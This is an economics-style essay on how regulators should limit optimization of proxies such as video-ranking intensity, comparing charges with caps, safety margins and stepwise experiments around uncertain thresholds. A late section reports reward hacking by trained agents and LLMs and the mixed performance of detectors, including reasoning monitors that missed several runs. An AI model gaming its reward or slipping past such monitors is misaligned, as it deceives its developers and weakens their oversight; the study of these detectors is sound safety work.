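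These figures measure how fast models improve, not how hard anyone optimizes a proxy. But if the platform's intensification sped up in proportion, from its original 0.25 per quarter, and the lag stayed at four quarters, the loss per quarter at correction would rise from 0.625 to about 0.76 at 1.1 times the pace. It would be 1.2 at 1.4 times the pace and 2.5 at twice the pace. At 2.9 times, the platform would reach the end of the scale before anyone corrected it. Within METR's range, the same annual review could be nearly as good as before or hardly any use.

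The pace could also exceed a steady doubling. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, any fixed review cycle would soon be too slow.

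Even observers with good access can report a warning sign late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had unusually good access to internal data, yet it published this view on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date.

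Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect models to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will determine how fast society changes. For instance, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, even if AI finds it quickly. They also see AI's performance on open-ended work falling further behind its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has progressed rapidly. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. METR's estimate rests largely on tasks with clear answers, so both accounts could be right.

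Whether a regulator can rely on monitoring and correction depends on where the system operates. A hospital has to buy a new diagnostic tool, train its staff and change its procedures, which gives a regulator time to watch. A video platform already has its users, and a software update can change what all of them see in a day, so the slowness of organizations offers little protection. If institutions change slowly, so do the committees and courts that have to approve a correction, which lengthens the lag. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that institutions need serious reform.

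AI can shorten part of the lag. Milli and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets' emotions and politics that they had asked readers, and the overall pattern of results was similar. A regulator could therefore use a model to classify millions of posts in the time it takes to survey a few hundred people, but would still have to ask users whether they were glad to have seen the posts.

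A regulator who can't shorten the lag enough can instead limit how far an operator may raise intensity between audits. Economic theory gives this some support. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modeled a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and found that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. On the video platform, a limit of 0.25 per quarter would keep the overshoot to 1 with a year's lag, however quickly the operator could move.

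## Why would a threshold call for a cap, and how large should the margin be?

Limiting how fast an operator raises intensity works well as long as the regulator can undo an overshoot. If crossing a threshold leaves a platform's viewers 30 units worse off permanently, the regulator must also decide how far the operator may raise intensity. It can hold the operator back with a cap or with a *charge*, a fee the operator pays for each unit of intensity. Both have recent advocates in AI policy. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that taxes on measurable activities can shape what companies do without prescribing technical requirements. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would instead regulate computing power with permits, much as the European Union regulates carbon emissions.

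Economists have argued over this choice for decades, mostly in connection with pollution. They usually defend a cap on the grounds that it keeps an activity short of a dangerous threshold. This works best when the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is.

### Charges and caps

With perfect information, a cap and a per-unit charge would be equivalent. Suppose the video platform's operator gains exactly the proxy's value, 10x − x²/2, so that another unit of intensity is worth 10 − x to it. Without regulation, it would choose x = 10. On the smooth platform, where viewers do best at x = 8, the regulator could cap x at 8 or charge 2 per unit. The operator would stop at 8 under either rule, since with the charge, going further would gain it less than 2 per unit.

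In practice, the operator knows more than the regulator about what intensity is worth. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which instrument does better when a regulator has to fix one of them before learning firms' true costs. His formula for the advantage of a charge over a cap is

σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

The formula concerns the costs and benefits of restraint, which here means lowering intensity below the level the operator would choose. C″ is how quickly the cost of another unit of restraint rises as the operator holds back further. B″ is how quickly the benefit of another unit changes, and it is negative because the first units of restraint remove the worst harm. Its size equals the slope of marginal harm, or how much more harm each unit of intensity does than the one before. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of another unit of restraint. A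 positive result favors a charge and a negative one favors a cap, so a charge is better if the cost of another unit of restraint rises more steeply than marginal harm.

On the platform, C″ is 1 because the value of another unit of intensity, 10 − x, falls by 1 with each unit added. Smooth divergence of x²/8 has marginal harm of x/4, which rises by 0.25 per unit, so B″ is −0.25 and the charge outperforms the cap by 0.375σ². If marginal harm rose by 4 per unit, the cap would outperform the charge by 1.5σ².

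Suppose another unit of intensity is worth either 11 − x or 9 − x, with equal probability, and only the operator knows which. Then σ² = 1. The regulator either caps x at 8 or charges 2 per unit, the marginal harm at x = 8 in both columns of the table.

| | Marginal harm rises by 0.25 per unit | Marginal harm rises by 4 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best setting | 7.2 or 8.8 | 7.8 or 8.2 |
| Setting under the cap | 8 | 8 |
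| Setting under the charge | 7 or 9 | 7 or 9 |
| Average loss under the cap | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average loss under the charge | 0.025 | 1.6 |

Under the charge, the operator goes further when intensity is worth more. This is nearly ideal if harm grows at an almost constant rate, but it works badly if harm accelerates. A threshold in a known place is the extreme case, because a tiny step across it does enormous damage. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but the operation would fail if too few came, so it is better to order the flights.

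Weitzman also noticed that charges can go badly wrong more easily than caps. If each additional unit of intensity is worth nearly the same to the operator, a small error in the charge produces a large change in behavior. Suppose that value fell by only 0.1 per unit. A charge that was 0.5 too low would then move the operator 5 units too far, half the length of the scale. This could be a problem with software, where an operator can often intensify optimization by changing a setting.

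The formula assumes that the regulator's errors about cost and about harm are unrelated. With proxies they may well be related, since the same gripping videos can make intensity both more profitable and more harmful. A charge would then lead the operator to choose the highest intensity when intensity is most harmful. If every extra unit of marginal gain brought half a unit of extra marginal harm, the smooth platform's charge would lose its advantage of 0.375σ², and the cap would be better by 0.125σ².

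The case for a charge is stronger when there are several operators. Suppose several platforms share the same video makers, so that harm depends on their combined intensity, and marginal harm rises by 4 per unit. If the value of intensity varies independently between platforms, their errors partly cancel out, and a uniform charge does as well as separate caps with four platforms and better with more. But tradable permits would give a cap much of the same flexibility, because the platforms that gain most from intensity could buy permits from the others. The rule also seems to apply when several governments regulate the same problem. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that each government should still compare the slopes of its own costs and benefits, provided the uncertainties in different places are independent.

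All of this matters only because regulators revise their rules slowly. Weitzman points out that if a regulator could adjust continually and firms responded at once, the choice of instrument would have to depend on other things. A longer lag keeps a poor choice in effect for longer.

### Calculating the margin

Whichever instrument the regulator uses, it still has to decide how much intensity to allow. In the threshold case, T is equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 10, and crossing it costs 30. Each unit of intensity between 4 and 10 therefore adds one-sixth to the chance of crossing, and 5 to the expected loss. The expected value delivered to viewers is

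10x − x²/2 − 5(x − 4).

Another unit of x adds 10 − x to the promise and 5 to the expected loss, so the best setting is x = 5, with an expected value of 32.5. The average value of T is 7, which makes the margin 2. Even at x = 5, there is a one-in-six chance that the platform has crossed the threshold.

The curve is flat near its peak, as it was in the smooth case. At x = 4, where the regulator believes there is no risk, viewers get 32 for certain. At x = 5, they get 37.5 if the platform is lucky and 7.5 if it is not. Moving from 5 to 4 removes all the risk the regulator believes exists and lowers expected value by only 0.5 units. Most people would probably accept this trade, which is a good reason to choose a somewhat larger margin than the calculation recommends.

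The margin depends heavily on the size of the loss from crossing the threshold. If that loss is L, the best setting is 10 − L/6, unless this falls below 4.

| Loss from crossing | Best setting | Margin below the average threshold | Chance of having crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | −1 | 67% |
| 18 | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 24 | 6 | 1 | 33% |
| 30 | 5 | 2 | 17% |
| 36 or more | 4 | 3 | 0% |

With a loss of 12, the regulator should let the platform go past the average threshold, even though it will probably cross the actual one. Staying at 4 would be safe, but viewers would get 32 instead of an expected 40. A threshold alone therefore doesn't justify a margin, even if crossing it is irreversible.

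With larger losses the best setting never falls below 4, but only because the regulator is certain that T isn't lower. Suppose the regulator admits a 1 percent chance that T lies between 0 and 4. For a loss of 30, this hardly changes the best setting. For a loss of 3,000, each unit of intensity below 4 adds 7.5 to the expected loss, and the best setting drops to 2.5. For a loss of 4,000 or more, it drops to zero, so the platform should not optimize at all. When the possible loss is catastrophic, the size of the margin can depend almost entirely on a small probability that nobody can measure well. Two regulators who agree about everything else could reasonably disagree about whether that probability is 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

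### From a cliff to a slope

Uncertainty about the threshold makes this calculation resemble one about a gradual harm. *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012), by the economist David Pannell on Pannell Discussions, explains why. Suppose a lake collapses when some measure of pollution passes 0.5. If its manager knows the threshold, keeping the measure from rising from 0.49 to 0.51 prevents certain disaster. But if 0.5 is only the manager's best guess and the true value could be quite different, the same action reduces the chance of disaster by only 4 percentage points in Pannell's example. Similarly, if the platform's regulator knows that T is 7, going from 6.9 to 7.1 causes a loss of 30. If T is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 10, the same step adds 3.3 percentage points to the chance of crossing, which is an expected loss of 1.

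This undermines the usual argument for a cap. With evenly spread beliefs, expected marginal harm is a constant 5 between x = 4 and x = 10, so its slope is zero. Weitzman's formula then favors a charge over a cap by 0.5σ², compared with 0.375σ² on the smooth platform. A charge of 5 per unit leads the operator to choose x = 5, and the operator adjusts correctly if intensity turns out to be worth slightly more or less than the regulator thought.

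However, this reversal depends on beliefs being evenly spread, or at least very broad. If the regulator's beliefs about T instead follow a bell curve with the same average of 7 and the same standard deviation of about 1.7, the best setting is about 5.4. Each further step toward 7 is riskier than the last, and at 5.4 the expected marginal harm is rising by about 2.4 per unit, so the formula favors a cap by 0.7σ². If the standard deviation is 3, the slope at the best setting is only about 0.35, and the formula favors the charge again. A regulator with a fairly good idea of where the threshold is should therefore prefer a cap, while one with very little idea has less reason to. This is a problem for the simple rule, because how little is known about thresholds in AI systems is often given as a reason for caps.

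Some readers of Pannell's post questioned whether disasters should be averaged in with other outcomes. Thomas Brinsmead compared the manager to someone picking berries near a cliff in fog, who would sensibly stay well back from where the edge might be. Pannell replied that giving bad outcomes much more weight raised the best level of protection only from 0.75 to 0.8. Brinsmead answered that the loss in this example was only about one and a half times the benefits at stake, and that a loss ten or more times as large would make a bigger difference. Pannell agreed that larger losses call for more protection, but doubted that such ratios are common, since environmental projects usually cost more than people expect. Both points hold for the platform. Uncertainty about T makes the expected loss rise gradually instead of all at once, but a large enough loss still pushes the best setting down to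 the lowest plausible value of T.

### How much does the instrument matter?

The formula shows which instrument is better but gives little indication of how much a regulator loses by choosing the other one. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, addressed this using a model of the world economy and climate with 13 uncertain quantities, including how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He searched for the best carbon tax and the best system of tradable permits, assuming that governments would not revise the policy for 50 years. He then compared the two under gradual and catastrophic damage.

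When damage grew with the square of warming, the best tax produced a net benefit of $138 billion, 590 percent more than the $20 billion from the best permit system. In the catastrophic version, damage was negligible up to about three degrees of warming and destroyed the economy above four. Permits then did better by more than $600 billion, but each policy was worth over $34 trillion, so the difference was only about 2 percent. It never exceeded 10 percent in any of the catastrophic cases Pizer tried, and he concludes that avoiding catastrophe is much more important than avoiding it efficiently.

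The tax worked because it was high. Under gradual damage, the best tax rose from about $8 per ton of carbon in 2010 to $30 in 2060, while under catastrophic damage it rose from $35 to more than $500. A tax that high restrains emissions more than necessary in most cases, but it also prevents the worst outcomes. The permits had a similar drawback. They fixed emissions, but the threshold was a temperature, and nobody knew exactly how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause. To be safe, the permit system had to restrict emissions more than was usually necessary. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it capped a stand-in for optimization intensity, such as computing power.

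Pizer's comparison favored permits in one way, because he assumed that everyone knew the threshold was at three degrees. He explains that uncertainty about its position would spread the damage over a wide range of temperatures and make it look gradual again, which would favor the tax. But his model also favored the tax in another way, because it considered only a limited number of possible futures, so a tax could be high enough to prevent disaster in all of them. A real regulator could not be sure that a tax was high enough.

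The video platform gives a similar result. The strictness of the instrument matters more than whether it is a cap or a charge. Suppose the regulator knows that T is 7, and another unit of intensity is again worth either 11 − x or 9 − x. Without regulation, the operator crosses the threshold in both cases, and the average value is 20.25. A cap at 7 raises it to 45.5. A charge has to be 4 per unit to keep the operator from crossing in either case. It brings the operator to 7 or to 5, for an average of 42.5, so the charge achieves 88 percent of the cap's improvement even when the regulator knows where the threshold is. A charge of only 2 lets the operator cross in the first case, and the average falls to 33.5.

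Europe's carbon market had this problem with its cap. According to Christoph, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed, so critics called the market a failure. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have now fallen by roughly 47 percent.

Harm that accumulates over many years usually strengthens the case for a charge. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 2000) examines greenhouse gases, whose harm depends on the total amount in the atmosphere. One year's emissions add little to that total, so each extra ton within the year does about the same harm as the last. The paper calculates that the advantage of a charge over a quantity limit was almost five times the limit's entire benefit. The exception is when the total is already so dangerous that its growth must be stopped quickly. If a ranking algorithm drove careful video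 makers away over ten years, a charge might work well for most of that time, but the regulator would need a firmer rule once only a few were left.

Another objection to charges applies particularly to AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a case where developers are more optimistic than society about the harm their systems may do. If the regulator cannot observe these beliefs, taxes on expected or actual harm generally fail to produce the right amount of testing and release. Suppose the platform's regulator makes the operator pay 30 if it crosses the threshold. An operator who shares the regulator's beliefs will stop at x = 5. But one who is convinced that T lies between 8 and 10 will go to 8, because it doesn't expect to pay, even though the regulator thinks there is a two-in-three chance of disaster at that point.

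A charge on each unit of intensity avoids part of this problem, because the operator pays it whether or not harm occurs. A cap avoids it too. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer to let the regulator decide directly whether a system needs a limited trial before general release. A cap therefore seems safer for a platform with one confident operator and a threshold in a roughly known place, though as much because of the operator's beliefs as because of the shape of the divergence.

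### When learning more calls for more caution

A regulator should sometimes tighten a cap as it learns more about a threshold. In this example, the loss stays at 30 and the average value of T stays at 7, while the spread of the regulator's beliefs about T varies. If T is above 10, the platform can never reach the threshold.

| Possible values of T | Best cap | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 7 | 7 | 0 |
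| 6 to 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 to 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4.35 to 9.65 | 4.35 | 2.65 |
| 4 to 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 to 11 | 6.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 12 | 7 | 0 |

If the range is narrow, each unit of intensity within it adds a lot of risk, so the cap should be at the bottom of the range. Widening the range a little lowers the bottom, so the cap should fall too. But widening it also means that each unit adds less risk. When T can be anywhere from 2 to 12, lowering the cap by one unit within that range reduces the chance of crossing the threshold by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 3. The first few units of intensity are worth more than that, so the best cap rises again.

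Brozovic and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, found the same pattern in a more realistic model. In their model, people release a pollutant into a body of water, such as a lake. Society benefits from the releases, but the harm grows with the square of the amount of pollutant in the water. Above a threshold, the lake itself adds more of the pollutant, as some lakes do when phosphorus returns to the water from the lake bed. The lake recovers if the pollution falls far enough. Random natural inputs also push the pollution up or down from year to year.

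A manager in this model who knows that the threshold is far away has no reason to hold back. With some uncertainty, restraint is worthwhile because it lowers a real chance of crossing. With a great deal of uncertainty, restraint reduces that chance too little to be worthwhile. This holds whether the uncertainty comes from not knowing where the threshold is or from wide variation in natural inputs. Some earlier studies had concluded that more uncertainty always calls for more caution. Brozovic and Schlenker attribute the difference partly to models that treat crossing as a one-time penalty, and partly to numerical methods too coarse to show the reversal.

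The pattern might explain some disagreements about policy. *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, a 2007 version of the study, describes pessimists and optimists who agree about the threshold's average position and how the system works. They differ only in that the pessimists are more uncertain. Better information should make the pessimists more cautious and the optimists less cautious. On the video platform, suppose one regulator thinks T lies between 2 and 12 and another thinks it lies between 5 and 9. If research halves both ranges without moving the average, the first should lower its cap from 7 to 4.5, and the second should raise its cap from 5 to 6. So "wait for better evidence" may be reasonable advice for one regulator and bad advice for another, even if both read the same studies.

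Most regulators would probably be uneasy about the bottom row of the table, where a cap of 7 has the highest expected value, 30.5, but carries an even chance of a permanent loss of 30. A cap of 2 would yield 18 with no risk. A regulator who gives particular weight to the worst outcome would set a cap much lower than 7, and would have less reason to relax it because of limited knowledge.

### When a possible collapse makes the best policy less careful

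A threat of disaster can be a reason to exploit something faster. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011), in *Optimal management with potential regime shifts*, study a resource such as a fishery that faces a possible *regime shift*, a lasting change in how a system behaves. Its manager wants to maximize the total value of all future catches, using a discount rate that counts later catches for less than earlier ones. Without any risk, the manager should let the fish stock settle at the size where one more fish adds to future growth at exactly the discount rate.

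Suppose growth equals s(1 − s), where s is the stock as a share of the most the sea can support. One more unit of stock then adds 1 − 2s to growth. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the best stock is 0.475. Now suppose disease also poses a risk of 10 percent a year of wiping out the fish, whatever the manager does. Fish left in the sea may never be caught, so the manager should behave as if the discount rate were 15 percent, and reduce the stock to 0.425. The risk of fire gives forest owners a similar reason to cut trees earlier.

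If heavier fishing makes the collapse more likely, there is also a reason to fish less, and either effect can be stronger. The result changes again if the fish survive the shift but grow more slowly afterwards. Polasky and colleagues summarize the four cases as follows.

| | The manager cannot affect the risk | The manager's actions affect the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The stock collapses | Exploit more | Either direction |
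| The stock survives but grows more slowly | No change | Exploit less |

Later work has weakened the bottom-right case's support for precaution. Polasky and colleagues had assumed that every extra fish is worth the same, however many the manager has already caught. Ren and Polasky (2014) found in *The optimal management of renewable resources* that the threat of a harmful shift can call for more aggressive use at reasonable parameter values. De Zeeuw and He (2017) found in *Managing a renewable resource facing the risk of a regime shift* that whether to be cautious depends partly on how willing people are to move consumption from one period to another, and that caution is still best if reducing the stock raises the risk steeply enough.

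The video platform is probably closer to a polluted lake than to a fishery, because crossing its threshold increases the harm but doesn't shut the platform down. In *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, De Zeeuw and Zemel model this kind of problem, in which pollution damage may jump abruptly at an unpredictable time, and find that the best policy is precautionary.

Even then, a regulator needs to know by how much restraint would lower the risk. At x = 5, the threshold platform has a one-in-six chance of losing 30 units. Suppose it had the same chance at every setting, perhaps because a rival service might lure away its video makers. The expected loss would still be 5, but the best intensity would be 10, because restraint would not make the platform safer.

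## Can a regulator approach a threshold in small steps?

A regulator could raise the cap in small steps, letting the operator increase intensity a little, checking for harm, and then allowing a little more. This works on the smooth platform, but on the threshold platform every measurement before the jump shows a divergence of zero.

Suppose the platform is at x = 4 and wants to reach 8, and T is again equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 10. If it goes there in one step, it avoids the threshold only if T lies above 8, which has a probability of 1/3. If it takes four steps of one unit, it survives the first with probability 5/6. T must then lie between 5 and 10, so it survives the second with probability 4/5, and so on. Its chance of surviving all four is

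5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3.

Each step is also riskier than the one before, because the threshold must lie in the range that remains. At x = 4, another unit of intensity is worth 6 and adds 5 to the expected loss. Once the platform has survived at x = 5, only five units remain, so another unit is worth only 5 and adds 30/5 = 6 to the expected loss. The regulator should stop at x = 5, even though nothing has gone wrong.

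### Experimenting once

In *Threatening thresholds*, the economist Florian Diekert (2017) found that this pattern holds quite generally. His main example is a freshwater reservoir near the sea. Its users draw an amount that has always been safe. They could draw more, but if the water table falls too far, saltwater will spoil the reservoir for good, and nobody knows where that point is. Drawing more reveals only whether the new level is safe, not how close it came to the limit. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon, which everyone knows will burst at some point.

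He shows that a single owner of the reservoir should either stay at the current level or make one increase at the start, then stay at the new level if the reservoir survives. Splitting the increase into smaller steps doesn't change the total risk and only postpones the benefits.

The best increase gets smaller as the known safe level rises, because the owner has more to lose and less to gain. In one of Diekert's examples, the benefit of water is the square root of the amount used, and the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the whole reservoir. If the owner already knows that a share s is safe, and values each year's benefits at β times those of the year before, the best increase is

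(1 − (1 + 2β)s) / 3β,

or zero if this is negative. With β = 0.95, an owner who knows of no safe level should draw 35 percent of the reservoir. One who knows that 20 percent is safe should add about 15 percent, and one who knows that 35 percent is safe should add nothing.

On the video platform, viewers lose very little from the delay that small steps cause. If the platform goes from 4 to 5 in four quarterly steps instead of at once, viewers lose an expected total of about 0.4 before it reaches 5. So Diekert's result gives a regulator little reason to avoid small steps, though it is a strong argument against relying on them for safety.

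A limit on step size can indirectly lead to more caution. Suppose the platform may go up by only 0.5 at a time and has survived at 4.5. Each further unit now adds about 5.5 to the expected loss, which is almost exactly what it is worth, so the best place to stop is about 4.55 instead of 5. Going straight to 5 was attractive partly because T might have been below 4.5, in which case moving from 4.5 to 5 would add no risk. Once the operator knows that T is higher, that reason no longer applies. Diekert finds the same effect in his model, where limits on step size lead to repeated experiments but a lower final level.

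Small steps don't become more useful if the harm is slow to appear. Diekert considers a reservoir that saltwater reaches only some time after the users have drawn too much water. The users don't learn of their mistake until the saltwater arrives, so they can't use the delay to test several levels of use safely, and a single increase at the start is still best.

Delay also makes it harder to tell which levels are safe. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) describes a climate model in which temperature lags behind the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so the world can cross a temperature threshold even if carbon dioxide stays constant. Similarly, if careful video makers leave a year after a ranking change, six months without problems at x = 5 do not show that 5 is safe.

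Diekert admits that few real resources follow his pattern of a single increase followed by either collapse or stability. He expects conditions outside his basic model to explain this, and some of those conditions make small steps worthwhile.

### When small steps pay

Small steps help if the damage depends on how far the operator overshoots the threshold. Suppose the platform permanently loses 15 for every unit it goes past T, instead of a fixed 30. If it goes from 4 to 8 in one step and crosses the threshold, it overshoots by 2 and loses 30 on average. If it takes four equal steps and stops as soon as it sees harm, it overshoots by only 0.5 and loses 7.5 on average. The chance of crossing is still two in three, but the expected loss falls from 20 to 5. This advantage disappears if the platform reaches 8 before it notices the harm.

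Diekert finds that gradual steps are best only if the loss grows strongly enough with the overshoot. In his simulations, a more patient owner makes a smaller share of the total increase in the first step.

Climate change may meet this condition. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who learns about a temperature threshold by observing the climate each period, and the learning continues for many periods. Diekert attributes this partly to damage that increases with the size of the overshoot, and partly to an economy that can't replace its power plants and factories quickly. But gradual learning did not justify weaker controls. In the 2012 version, possible tipping points raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent.

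Small experiments are also more useful if the threshold is reversible. Suppose the platform tries x = 7 for a week. If divergence jumps, T is below 7 and the next trial is at 5.5; otherwise, the next trial is at 8.5. Three such trials narrow T down to a range of 0.75. On average, 1.5 of them cross the threshold. Viewers lose about 2.3 in each week spent past it, at a rate of 30 per quarter, so they lose about 3.5 over the whole search. The operator can then choose the bottom of the remaining range, which delivers 42.8 per quarter on average, compared with 32 at x = 4. This gain makes up for the losses from the search in about a month.

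Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, studied a pollutant whose damage a manager can reverse at some cost. They found that the best series of experiments can cross the same threshold several times before the manager stops experimenting. A manager who gives more weight to the future should also experiment more, because the benefits of the knowledge come later.

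However, experimenting is not a form of caution. Rogers (2013), in *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations*, simulated a shallow lake and found that a manager who counts information as a benefit generally accepts a greater risk of crossing the threshold.

### Warnings before the jump

Diekert's argument assumes that a safe step reveals nothing about the distance to the threshold. But some natural systems show signs that a threshold is near. After a storm stirs up mud in a clear lake, the water clears over time. As the lake approaches a *tipping point*, beyond which it would stay murky, the processes that clear the water weaken, so the lake takes longer to recover, which ecologists call *critical slowing down*.

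Slow recovery can be detected from ordinary measurements, without waiting for a storm and timing the recovery. When recovery is slow, new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded, so fluctuations grow and each measurement looks more like the last. In the simplest model, if a fraction a of every disturbance remains a week later, the variance of the fluctuations is proportional to 1/(1 − a²). When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even if the weather is no rougher.

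*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* describes a test of this idea on a whole lake. Over three years, researchers gradually added top predators to destabilize the food web, and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete, but the food web was already reorganizing by then.

Spanbauer, Allen and colleagues (2014), in *Prolonged Instability Prior to a Regime Shift*, found that most species in another lake showed no warning signs before the lake changed, and that nobody could have known in advance which ones would. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) points out that some abrupt shifts do not involve critical slowing down. False alarms are possible too, because rougher weather also increases the variance. On a video platform, an election could make viewers' satisfaction more erratic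 without bringing the platform any closer to a threshold.

An imperfect warning can still be useful. Suppose the regulator has a detector that covers the next unit. It raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if T lies in that unit, and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. The platform has survived at x = 5, where the regulator would stop without the detector.

| Next step | Chance that T lies in it | Value of the step | Expected loss without a detector | Expected loss if the detector is silent |
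|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 20% | 4.5 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 6 to 7 | 25% | 3.5 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| 7 to 8 | 33% | 2.5 | 10 | 3 |

If the detector stays silent, the regulator can let the platform go to 7, one step at a time. The platform should stop there, because the threshold is by then so likely to be close that a detector that misses one threshold in five is too risky to rely on. A detector that missed half of all thresholds would justify going only to 6. Small steps are therefore useful if the regulator learns something between them, and how far the platform can go depends on how reliable the detector is.

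### Is there time to act?

A warning is useful only if the regulator can respond before the jump. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) examines this with a model of a lake fishery that can collapse from overfishing, which managers can reduce quickly, or from shoreline building, which destroys habitat that takes years to restore. Managers could prevent a collapse caused by fishing even after it had begun, but they had to act long before one caused by building. The warning signals rose sharply only once the collapse was under way, which was usually too late if building was the cause.

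Biggs's own institute, the Stockholm Resilience Centre, concludes in a 2010 summary that waiting for evidence of harm before acting is ill-advised in such systems. Biggs and her coauthors suggest that researchers should work out what level of a warning signal calls for action, not only whether the signal is rising.

An operator can lower optimization intensity quickly by changing a setting, but the regulator may take much longer to act. Suppose a platform raises intensity by 0.25 per quarter and a warning appears 0.5 below the threshold, which leaves two quarters to respond. If officials need four quarters to study the warning and issue an order, the platform will cross the threshold before they finish. The regulator could avoid this by requiring in advance that any warning automatically return the platform to its previous setting while officials investigate.

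Automatic responses would make the rules less steady, since some alarms would be false. Some unsteadiness may be unavoidable. Tankov (2025) modeled climate policy when nobody can be sure whether the world has already passed a tipping point, and found that the best policy alternates between strong and weak limits as the perceived danger changes. Operators would probably find such a policy hard to plan for.

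### Detectors for reward hacking

There is less reason to expect critical slowing down in an AI system that changes its strategy. Pan and colleagues' larger highway agents stopped their car on the ramp because doing so raised the proxy more, and nothing like a lake's ability to recover had to weaken first. Pan and colleagues report that such transitions came with little warning, and that extrapolating from visible trends would have missed some of them.

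They therefore tried to detect the bad behavior itself. Their detectors compared each trained agent with a smaller one that people had checked and found acceptable, and gave the trained agent a high anomaly score if the two would often act differently in the same situation. The researchers then calculated how often a problematic agent scored higher than an acceptable one. By chance, this would happen 50 percent of the time.

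Each of the three reported detectors scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks. For the highway agents that stopped on the ramp, the two detectors based on the average difference in behavior scored 53 and 55 percent, while the one based on the range of differences scored 71 percent. On another traffic task, the range detector scored 57 percent and the other two scored 75 percent. A regulator facing a new kind of failure wouldn't know which detector to trust. The tests were also small, with 10 to 23 agents per task.

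More recent detectors do better. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, grading criteria and overall scores, but not to the separate grade that excluded the planted bonus. They compared it with general-purpose coding agents and with monitors that read the model's written reasoning one step at a time. The table shows when three of these detectors placed the start of hacking in the six runs where it occurred.

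| Training data and rewarded feature | Main onset date (step) | Specialized agent | General coding agent (Claude Haiku) | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, blessings | 68 | 75 | 101 | Missed |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 86 | 100 | Missed |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 150 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 383 | 331 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 158 | Missed |
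| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The best detector usually came within about 15 steps of the onset. Its largest error was in the fixed-format run, where the onset was unclear. This accuracy matters because in every other run, use of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps of onset. But the agent works partly by comparing early answers with late ones, so it is better at dating a change that has happened than at predicting one. And since hacking occurred in all six runs, the comparison doesn't show how often a detector would raise a false alarm on a healthy run.

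In the same study, Wang and colleagues found a possible early sign of which kind of hacking would begin first. They looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and measured whether the rewarded feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. They expressed this as an odds ratio, where 1 means no connection. In the instruction-following runs, the ratio was 1.09 for certain words, 0.86 for the fixed format and 0.53 for self-praise, and hacking began in that order. The health runs followed the same pattern. This is probably because training reinforces a feature early if it happens to accompany good answers. The ratio could help developers decide which flaws to watch first, but only among flaws they already know about, and six runs is a small sample.

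If a model learns to cheat during training, a late alarm can still be useful because the developer can discard the model before it harms the public. Testing before release therefore makes some thresholds effectively reversible, but not those that appear only when people use the system.

### Trials on a few users

An operator can also try a higher intensity on a small share of its users. A regulator can supervise such a trial in a *regulatory sandbox*, which lets companies test products on a limited scale under relaxed rules. Whether this makes the search for a threshold less harmful depends on what causes the jump.

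Suppose it depends on each viewer's own exposure, perhaps because people start to watch compulsively once their feed is tuned past T. The platform could put six groups, each with 1 percent of its viewers, at x = 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Each group that crosses the threshold loses 30, which is 0.3 when averaged over all viewers. On average 3.5 groups would cross, for a total loss of about 1. The trial would locate T to within one unit, and everyone else could then have the highest setting that proved safe. That setting would deliver 42.4 on average, compared with an expected 32.5 under the best cap without a trial. But the loss would be permanent for viewers in the groups that crossed, so the regulator would need to make sure they had agreed to the risk.

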